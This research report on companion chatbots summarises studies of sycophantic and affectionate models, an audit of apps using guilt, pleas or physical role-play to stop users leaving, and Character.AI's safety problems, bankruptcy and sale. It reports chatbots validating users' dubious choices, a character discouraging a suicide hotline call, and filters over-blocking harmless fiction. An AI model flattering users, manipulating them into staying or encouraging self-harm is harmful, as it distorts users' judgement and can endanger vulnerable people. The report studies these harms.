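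Participants in these experiments rated the approving and disapproving models as equally objective. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this means that users could not tell when a model was being too agreeable. The article also reports that models rarely said outright that users were right and often used neutral, academic-sounding language. For example, when one user asked if it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed for two years, the model called the behaviour unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

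However, people notice flattery when researchers ask about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, with an effect size of 2.32. A person can apparently see that a chatbot is agreeable and still accept its verdict as fair.

Warnings do little to reduce the influence of flattering chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw a longer version that also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing. Both banners slightly reduced trust (effect sizes of 0.11 to 0.18) and people's interest in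 coming back. Neither had a significant effect on how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic adviser

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and a neutral one. The team, which includes the researchers from the Oxford warmth study, created the neutral version by removing validating phrases from the model's ordinary replies. They ran five experiments with 3,075 people in total.

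People said they looked to friends and family more than to AI for understanding and recognition of their strengths. But after discussing a personal problem with one of the chatbots, they rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for understanding them and recognizing their strengths, and rated the two about equally on practical advice. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (effect size 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

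The longest experiment assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could easily do harm. By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

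The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, an effect size of 0.20). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. This outcome was planned, but only as an exploratory one.

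Several feared effects did not appear. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as those in the neutral group and felt no less understood by them. They were no less humble about their opinions, and their mood over the three weeks was no better or worse. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. That experiment measured different things from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that some of the large gap they found came from the disapproving chatbot.

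In the last of the five experiments, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

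### A limit to how much flattery people want

People prefer flattery to neutrality or criticism, but more flattery does not always please them more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a chatbot's default behaviour with one objective and two sycophantic versions in everyday tasks. People were least satisfied with the objective version, which scored 3.76 compared with 4.41 for the default, and they felt less respected by it. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, perhaps because ordinary models already flatter about as much as people like.

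Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found stronger evidence against a demand for extra flattery. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice without help, after talking to an ordinary AI model, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

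The ordinary model was sycophantic too, being 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. For example, someone inclined to give the stranger almost nothing would tend to give somewhat more after the chat. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the model to push people further apart.

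The extra sycophantic model was 59 points more likely to mention supporting arguments. It cancelled most of the benefit but did not push people significantly further apart than no chat did. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model.

These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to, partly because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a critical adviser. A model can also raise points that someone facing an investment decision hadn't considered, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account and may have little to offer besides a verdict. People probably bring quarrels to companion chatbots more often than investment decisions, so the experiments of Cheng and colleagues are the closer match.

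### Affection over four weeks

A chatbot can also please people by behaving like a friend or partner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies such relationship-seeking, which it defines as showing a personality, joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have personal experiences, and confiding in the user more over time. The definition does not include agreeing with the user, but steering a model towards affection may also make it agree more, as it did with Claude.

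The researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, to five levels of relationship-seeking, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (strongly relationship-seeking). They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The conversations were about either emotional and personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

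On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The engagement gap shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

People who used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting increased over the month in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending as much as a sign of growing attachment.

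In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. If the conversations are also emotional, the figure is one in 11. The researchers treat the pattern as an early sign of dependency, but it is based on trends in ratings and is not a diagnosis.

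Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. A typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.28. So most people would probably find a chatbot that declares its love at every turn less attractive than a moderately friendly one, and a company would gain little by making it so affectionate. This may not hold for people who deliberately choose a possessive character on Character.AI, such as a jealous mafia boss.

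Extreme coldness had a downside too. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

The affectionate versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, they made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way) or to loneliness and social connection (0.04, with a margin of 0.06). These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but small average benefits or harms over four weeks. They are weaker evidence about the effects on a lonely person who talks to a companion for hours every night.

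### Appeals when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether six companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation. On each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
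|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app. Including it would lower the figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases, companions said they would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss out on, or described physically holding the user back.

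The audit cannot show whether any company designed these answers. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a clingy farewell could have come from a possessive character description or from romantic fiction in the model's training data. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

To see whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built with GPT-4. Each participant said goodbye, received one of six answers, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

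| Answer to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra seconds | Likelihood of quitting the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

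All five appeals kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because people were enjoying themselves. The hint made people curious, while the other appeals tended to provoke short, annoyed replies. Among 250 people who kept writing after an appeal, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite.

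The plea "I need you!" is the closest to what users call love-bombing. It was the least effective of the five at keeping people, and it made them much more likely to say they would quit. The hint, which contained no affection, kept people longest and had no significant negative effect. A company that wanted longer sessions would therefore do better to have its chatbot arouse curiosity than declare love, and users would be less likely to object.

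But these participants had only just met Jessie. With the hint, chatting for 15 minutes beforehand instead of 5 made no difference. Guilt had no effect, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, which the researchers did not test. The appeals also depend on users saying goodbye, which they did in only 11.5% of conversations in a year of data from Flourish.

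### Liking now and benefit later

Most ratings capture how a person feels at the end of a conversation, but a bad reply may do harm later, and to someone else. The man who quit his job can rate the chatbot's praise at once, while his wife, who may have to live with the result, never rates it. Early ratings also overstate how much people will like an affectionate chatbot. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, affection had an 11-point advantage in first conversations, nearly three times its advantage after 20 conversations. If the decline continued at the same rate, the advantage would disappear after about 32 conversations, or a little over six weeks. Preference training often relies on ratings of single replies, so it may teach a model to give replies that people will soon tire of.

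Asking long-term users what they want would only partly solve this. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot can change what people feel and value, so their later approval may result from using it. Someone who gets used to a chatbot that never misunderstands them may find friends tiring and sincerely prefer the chatbot. The argument is philosophical, but the three-week experiment found lower social satisfaction and the four-week one found a greater wish for AI companionship, both small effects of the kind it predicts.

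Still, a chatbot that brings no lasting benefit isn't necessarily harmful. People enjoy novels and television without expecting them to reduce depression, and a companion that makes ten minutes of the day more pleasant has some value. The difference between enjoyment and lasting benefit matters most when people rely on the chatbot for a judgement, as in a quarrel, or when it replaces something that would have done them more good.

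There is also evidence of benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness because people feel heard. Their data came partly from 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI wellbeing app. By the sixth week, users had more positive emotions than a control group (an effect size of 0.33), and their loneliness had fallen faster, though the app did not reduce negative emotions. This result may not apply to apps designed for romance or fiction. Neither finding shows that flattery caused the benefits.

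*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of a companion app, gives a less favourable picture. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the size of the indirect link. A user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with others.

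The study did not assign anyone to use the app more or less. It measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who were already unhappy or isolated may have turned to the app more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the study did not measure how flattering or affectionate the characters were.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some regular users of a companion app a more flattering version and others a less flattering one for several months, while tracking their friendships as well as their ratings. Chai's ranking experiment shows that an app can randomly assign versions to its users, but it did not measure whether those users became lonelier.

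## Balancing restriction against engagement

Dangerous conversations with companion chatbots are rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly interrupt people who are not in danger. A less sensitive detector interrupts fewer of them but misses more people who are in danger. A company also needs enough income to stay in business. Character.AI did not have enough, and its safety measures are at most part of the reason.

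### Why every filter setting makes mistakes

Suppose users have a million conversations, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, need an intervention, for example because the user is planning to hurt themselves. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (all these numbers are invented). It makes 950 correct interventions and 19,980 mistaken ones. In general,

share of interventions that are mistaken = (1 − p) × f / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

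where p is the share of conversations that need an intervention, c is the fraction of those the detector catches, and f is the fraction of the others it wrongly flags. Here the share is 19,980 / 20,930, or about 95%.

A detector of this kind usually gives each conversation a risk score, and the company chooses the score at which it intervenes. A murder scene in a thriller may score higher than a quiet message from someone who has lost hope, so no threshold perfectly separates conversations that signal real risk from those that don't. The table shows two more thresholds for the same invented detector.

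| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations interrupted | Share of interventions mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 300 | 1,998 | 74% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 99,900 | 99% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 72 needless interruptions for each extra dangerous conversation caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 2,000. Whether that is too many depends on what the interruption does. If it only adds a helpline number below the reply, 2,000 interruptions may be acceptable for reaching one suicidal person. If it ends the conversation or makes a trusted character recite a stock refusal, it does much more harm, because some of the people interrupted will be lonely and take it as rejection.

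Frequent users see these mistakes often. At the middle threshold, someone who has 40 harmless conversations a month has a 55% chance of at least one needless interruption (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, since a horror writer might trigger the detector every night and someone who talks about gardening might never trigger it.

A company can reduce the trade-off by using two thresholds, offering a helpline at the low one and stopping the conversation only at the high one. It can also be stricter with groups where danger is more common. If 1% of a group's conversations needed an intervention, 68% of interventions at the middle threshold would be wrong, instead of 95%. A better detector would also help, but for half of its interventions to be right, it would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,000 harmless conversations, instead of one in 50.

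Character.AI seems to have both restricted harmless content and allowed harmful content. Its chief executive admitted that the filter caught harmless fiction. Yet reporters found many characters devoted to suicide on the site, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). Some of these characters claimed expertise in suicide prevention in their descriptions but led users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One discouraged the reporters from calling a suicide hotline.

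Ryan (2026) reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that investigators from the New York attorney general's office later recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing, or about 13 an hour, on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. The testers were presumably looking for failures, so ordinary teenagers may have encountered fewer, and the company disputed the attorney general's description of its safety practices. Still, moving the threshold cannot fix a filter that blocks dragons but allows these interactions.

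### Character.AI's limits for minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and the company didn't tell his parent or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*). The company introduced its separate model for under-18s that December. By August 2025, it also notified users who had been on the platform for more than an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*.

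A separate model for teenagers lets a company be strict with them without making adults' characters duller, but Character.AI gave up on this arrangement within a year. On 29 October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they could chat for two hours a day at first, and then for less. The company cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reports that in September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected minors.

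The company did not remove minors from the site altogether. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including Stories, and that the site lacked parental controls and adequate filtering. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first case a state has brought over harm from a chatbot.

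Around the same time, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle several lawsuits by families in Colorado, Florida, Texas, New York and elsewhere. The settlements do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries, and new lawsuits followed. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In August, a law firm filed another suit alleging addiction, self-harm and sexual exploitation among young users (Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026)).

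### Why the company ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court application filed the next day cited high costs and possible liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company told the court that legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

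Character.AI's accounts show that it spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. It then cut the bill by renting cheaper hardware and further training other developers' open models instead of building its own. From January to August 2026, computing cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, and pay and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month. Total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, less than even the reduced computing bill.

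By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. If spending on computing and pay that month was near its average for the year, it exceeded revenue by about $4 million, so roughly half of the loss came from other costs. These would include legal fees, but the published figures do not show how large those were.

Some people blame the collapse on restrictions. *Týden s technologiemi*, a column in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, attributes it to virtual sex and a puritanical American attitude to erotica. Many users had also threatened to leave in the spring, when new filters and age checks arrived. The company does not list users leaving over safety measures among its reasons, but it has little reason to complain about safety while it is trying to sell itself and dozens of attorneys general are watching.

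The number of users may well have fallen. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users in February 2025, and Mint gives about 12 million at the time of the bankruptcy, though the Los Angeles Times still reported more than 20 million. If the lower figure is right, the site lost 8 million. The company said that about 10% of its users had identified themselves as minors, according to Origo's *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot* (2025). That would be about 2 million people, so the ban could directly explain a quarter of the loss, or more if many teenagers had lied about their age. The rest would have left while the company was also introducing advertising, tightening limits on free use and removing models that users liked.

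Losing users may not have hurt the company financially. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* cites an estimate that the average active user brought in 44 cents in August 2026 and cost 58 cents in computing. If a million average users had left, the company would have lost $440,000 in monthly revenue and saved up to $580,000 in computing costs.

At the 2025 price of $9.99 a month, the $2.8 million in subscription revenue that August would have come from about 280,000 people, or just over 2% of users. A filter that drove many of these subscribers away could have seriously damaged the company. But $2.8 million was the company's highest monthly subscription revenue on record, and it came nine months after the ban on minors' chats and three months after the revolt over the new model and filters. Subscriptions might have grown faster without the restrictions,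 or the remaining subscribers might have paid more. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that safety measures did not bankrupt the company by driving away paying users.

Users spent an average of two hours a day talking to the characters, according to Finance.ua, so low engagement was not the problem either. Every reply also had to be computed. One popular Reddit post during the spring revolt was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". Somebody worried about dependence might count its writer as a success, but a company that depends on engagement would count them as a loss.

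### The sale

The sale made the records of past conversations a separate safety issue. A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to block it because it would transfer chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the coalition also said that the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. If Character.AI's detector resembled the hypothetical one, most of those scores belong to people who were never in danger. Monitoring users more closely to protect them therefore also creates sensitive records, which may be wrong and may outlast the company.

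The only bidder known before the auction was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November whose name combines two of the stock expressions users had mocked for years. It opened with a $10 million offer. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. However, the draft contract stated that users' consents allowed the buyer to keep processing the data for the same purposes as before, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

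On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million including other considerations (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Adults' data will move with the platform so they can keep using their accounts, and the company says this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). A judge still has to approve the sale, and the hearing is scheduled to begin on 7 December.

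### Age tiers

An age tier gives minors a stricter version of the product or excludes them from part of it. This helps because a single filter treats all users the same, and a scene suitable for a 30-year-old may be unsuitable for a 13-year-old. An age tier can also make a detector more accurate if serious trouble is more common among younger users.

To do this, the company needs a second detector, for age. Suppose 10% of 12 million users are minors, and the age check identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors (both rates are invented). It finds 1.08 million minors, misses 120,000 and puts 540,000 adults in the stricter tier, where they make up a third of users. The share of people wrongly flagged is much lower than for crises, because minors are far more common than crises, but annoying half a million adults is still a serious problem for a company that is already losing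 money.

Those adults can usually prove their age by giving up some privacy. MEXC News reports that Character.AI planned to check ages with its own models and outside tools, including those of Persona, an identity-checking company. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes praise from child-safety advocates, but also doubts about the age checks and about whether the limit would address the broader harms of chatbots.

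There is little direct evidence on whether age tiers work. New York's tests, the closest thing to an audit, found many failures on accounts openly registered to children. If the testers used the separate model for minors, the tier itself was weak, as well as the age checks. Nobody has published a comparison of teenagers' wellbeing before and after Character.AI closed open-ended chat, or counted how many moved to other apps. Age tiers also don't protect vulnerable adults, and they don't reduce flattery unless the company also makes the younger tier less flattering.

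### Keeping old versions

When a company retires a model, it can keep the old one available to people who are attached to it. This spares them the sudden loss of a familiar character, and the new model does not have to suit everyone. Replika and OpenAI both restored old versions for some users after an outcry, which shows how strongly those users wanted them. No published study followed the same users through the loss and the return, so it is not known whether restoring an old version ends the distress.

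The drawbacks of keeping an old model available depend on why the company replaced it. If the company wanted to save money, keeping an expensive model for a minority of users defeats the purpose. If the old model was dangerous, users who stay with it are still exposed to the danger, and those most eager to stay may be the ones most at risk. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o.

Offering old versions is therefore a reasonable remedy for changes of style, but a poor one for safety faults. A company could sometimes address a safety fault and preserve the old style by keeping the old model and adding a new output filter, though the filter would have its own side effects.

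### Personality settings

A personality setting would serve users who want opposite things, such as the people who complained about Replika's advances and the people who missed them. It would also make complaints easier to interpret. If a character flirts while romance is switched off, the model is failing to follow an instruction, and developers can test for that directly.

The steering experiments are good evidence that developers can adjust a chatbot's manner by degrees. However, Replika's chatbot reportedly did not follow the app's menu of relationships. Adding a menu is easy, but getting the model to follow it through a conversation of several hundred messages takes training and testing.

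Settings also let people choose what is bad for them. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let people pick among three chatbots, a majority picked the sycophantic one, so many users would probably set a slider for agreement near the flattering end. It seems wiser to let people adjust endearments, humour, formality and romance, but not how readily the chatbot endorses a false belief. The advice experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support for this division, since a warm tone did not make approval more persuasive. But training a model to be warm made it less accurate in the Oxford study, so a company would have to test each warmth setting for errors.

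### Gradual and announced changes

A company can tell users about a change in advance and introduce it in stages. An announcement lets them save conversations, finish a story or say goodbye. It also spares them from wondering whether they imagined the difference, as Character.AI users did in the summer of 2024. Character.AI gave 27 days' notice of its ban on minors' chats and gradually reduced their daily limit.

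Evidence that advance notice reduces distress is weak, and many people were distraught over GPT-4o's final retirement despite about two weeks' notice. Notice probably helps more with confusion and anger than with grief.

Releasing a change in stages has a firmer justification, because it lets a company measure the change's effects. If the company gives the new version to a random 5% of adult users and keeps the old one for the rest, it can compare declarations of love, cancelled subscriptions and complaints about coldness between two groups that otherwise differ only by chance. This would settle many of the arguments that users have been unable to settle from Reddit posts. Chai ran similar experiments to measure engagement, so they are feasible.

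The main drawback of introducing a fix gradually is delay. A company that discovers its chatbot encouraging suicide should not take a month to introduce the fix, and a regulator may not allow that long, since Italy's gave Replika only 20 days. The affected users should also know that they are in a test. Knowing this could affect what they report, so the company should measure what the chatbot does as well as ask people how they feel.

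### Release tests that look for opposite faults

The remaining remedy is to test a model for flattery, coldness and over-refusal before release, alongside the usual tests for dangerous replies. This most directly targets overcorrection, because a fix for one fault must also pass a test for the opposite fault. OpenAI did not require a test for flattery before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

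A single combined score is inadequate because it can hide faults that have become worse. Suppose an update cuts flattery from 30% of test conversations to 10% but raises coldness from 5% to 20% and over-refusal from 2% to 4% (invented numbers). The average of the three falls from 12.3% to 11.3%, so the update looks like an improvement. The company should instead set a limit for each fault and refuse to release a model that exceeds any of these limits.

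Such tests need a lot of conversations to detect small changes. For a comparison of two versions, a common rule of thumb is

conversations needed per version = 16 × r × (1 − r) / d²

where r is the average rate of the fault and d is the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size. To detect a rise in over-refusal from 2% to 3%, a company would need about 3,900 harmless conversations with each version. Software can produce and grade these cheaply, but people should check a sample, especially for coldness, which depends on what the user expected of that character.

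The evidence for this kind of testing is better than for the other remedies in one respect. Experiments on anti-sycophancy training have shown that one fault can shrink while another grows, and Anthropic found such an overcorrection in its own tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody has shown that companion apps that use such tests have happier or healthier users as a result. Tests also only find faults, and fixing them requires changes to the training and somebody with the authority to delay a launch.

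### What the law requires

California and New York were early to regulate companion chatbots, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table compares their main provisions. China's column describes the draft, which is not binding.

| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Where a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours after that | Prominent notice, repeated when a user seems too dependent |
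| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect the risk and refer the user to crisis services | A human takes over, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | No separate rule | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | No separate rule | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
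| Induced dependence | No general ban | No general ban | Companies may not make dependence a design goal or obstruct users who want to leave |

California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a person's social needs over many conversations, so it could apply to some general assistants as well as dedicated apps. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. New York's law has applied since November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

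Neither state's law addresses flattery. An earlier version of California's bill, which PYMNTS described in August 2025, came closer to restricting induced dependence. It would have banned reward systems that encourage use, but legislators removed that ban before passing the bill. The remaining provisions on dependence mostly require disclosure, which had no detectable effect in the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Reminders to take a break might work better because they interrupt the session.

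The Chinese draft dealt with dependence much more directly. Its rule against obstructing departure would seem to forbid the pleas and guilt trips that some companion apps use when a user says goodbye. Another provision called for advance notice when a company withdraws a feature, which would have applied to the sudden removals that upset many Replika and ChatGPT users. But the draft had no specific rule against praising or agreeing with users more than they deserve. It also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence. This brings back the problem of the detector, with the further drawback that the company must keep judging every user's mental state.

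US regulators have asked for more than these laws require. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government. The letter creates no new legal duty, but prosecutors could use existing consumer protection law against a company that ignored it. More state laws on chatbot safety are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The GUARD Act, a bill US senators introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions altogether.

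### Stricter limits and the adults who object

People who want stricter limits argue that missing a crisis is far worse than interrupting a story needlessly, because a missed crisis can end in a death. They would accept thousands of needless interruptions to avoid one missed crisis. They add that companies have had years to get this right voluntarily. Steve Padilla, the lead author of California's bill, said that children "cannot be used as guinea pigs" for new products. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, accused Character.AI's chatbots of drawing vulnerable young people into volatile and sexually inappropriate conversations. The case is strongest for children, who cannot be expected to recognise manipulation, and for people in crisis, who may be unable to look after themselves.

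Adult users object that companies restrict everyone with protections designed for children. They want to write about violence, have a romance with a fictional character or simply talk to the companion they pay for, and they see little connection between this and a 14-year-old's death. Many also resent having to prove their age to a company that might later sell their conversations. The attorneys general who opposed the sale shared this concern about the privacy of users' conversations.

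Character.AI made a version of the adults' argument in the Garcia case, where its lawyers argued that the chatbot's conversations with Setzer were protected speech (Puck). After a ruling in May 2025, the company sought an immediate appeal on whether the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, gives users a right to receive what a chatbot writes (MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025)). If courts accepted that argument, states could find it harder to restrict what chatbots write for adults. Rules on disclosure and referrals to crisis services would probably be easier to defend, because they add information without restricting the conversation.

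The two sides could agree on much of this. Reliable age tiers, a low threshold for helpline messages and a high threshold for blocking scenes would protect many of the people the first group worries about while leaving most adult fiction alone. They would still disagree about flattery, which adults often choose but which may also affect people who never use the chatbot. If a companion persuades the man who quit his job that he owes his wife no explanation, she is affected without having consented. But the evidence of harm is still too uncertain to justify banning flattering chatbots for adults. A requirement to measure flattery and publish the results would be much easier to justify, because people who like flattery could still have it.
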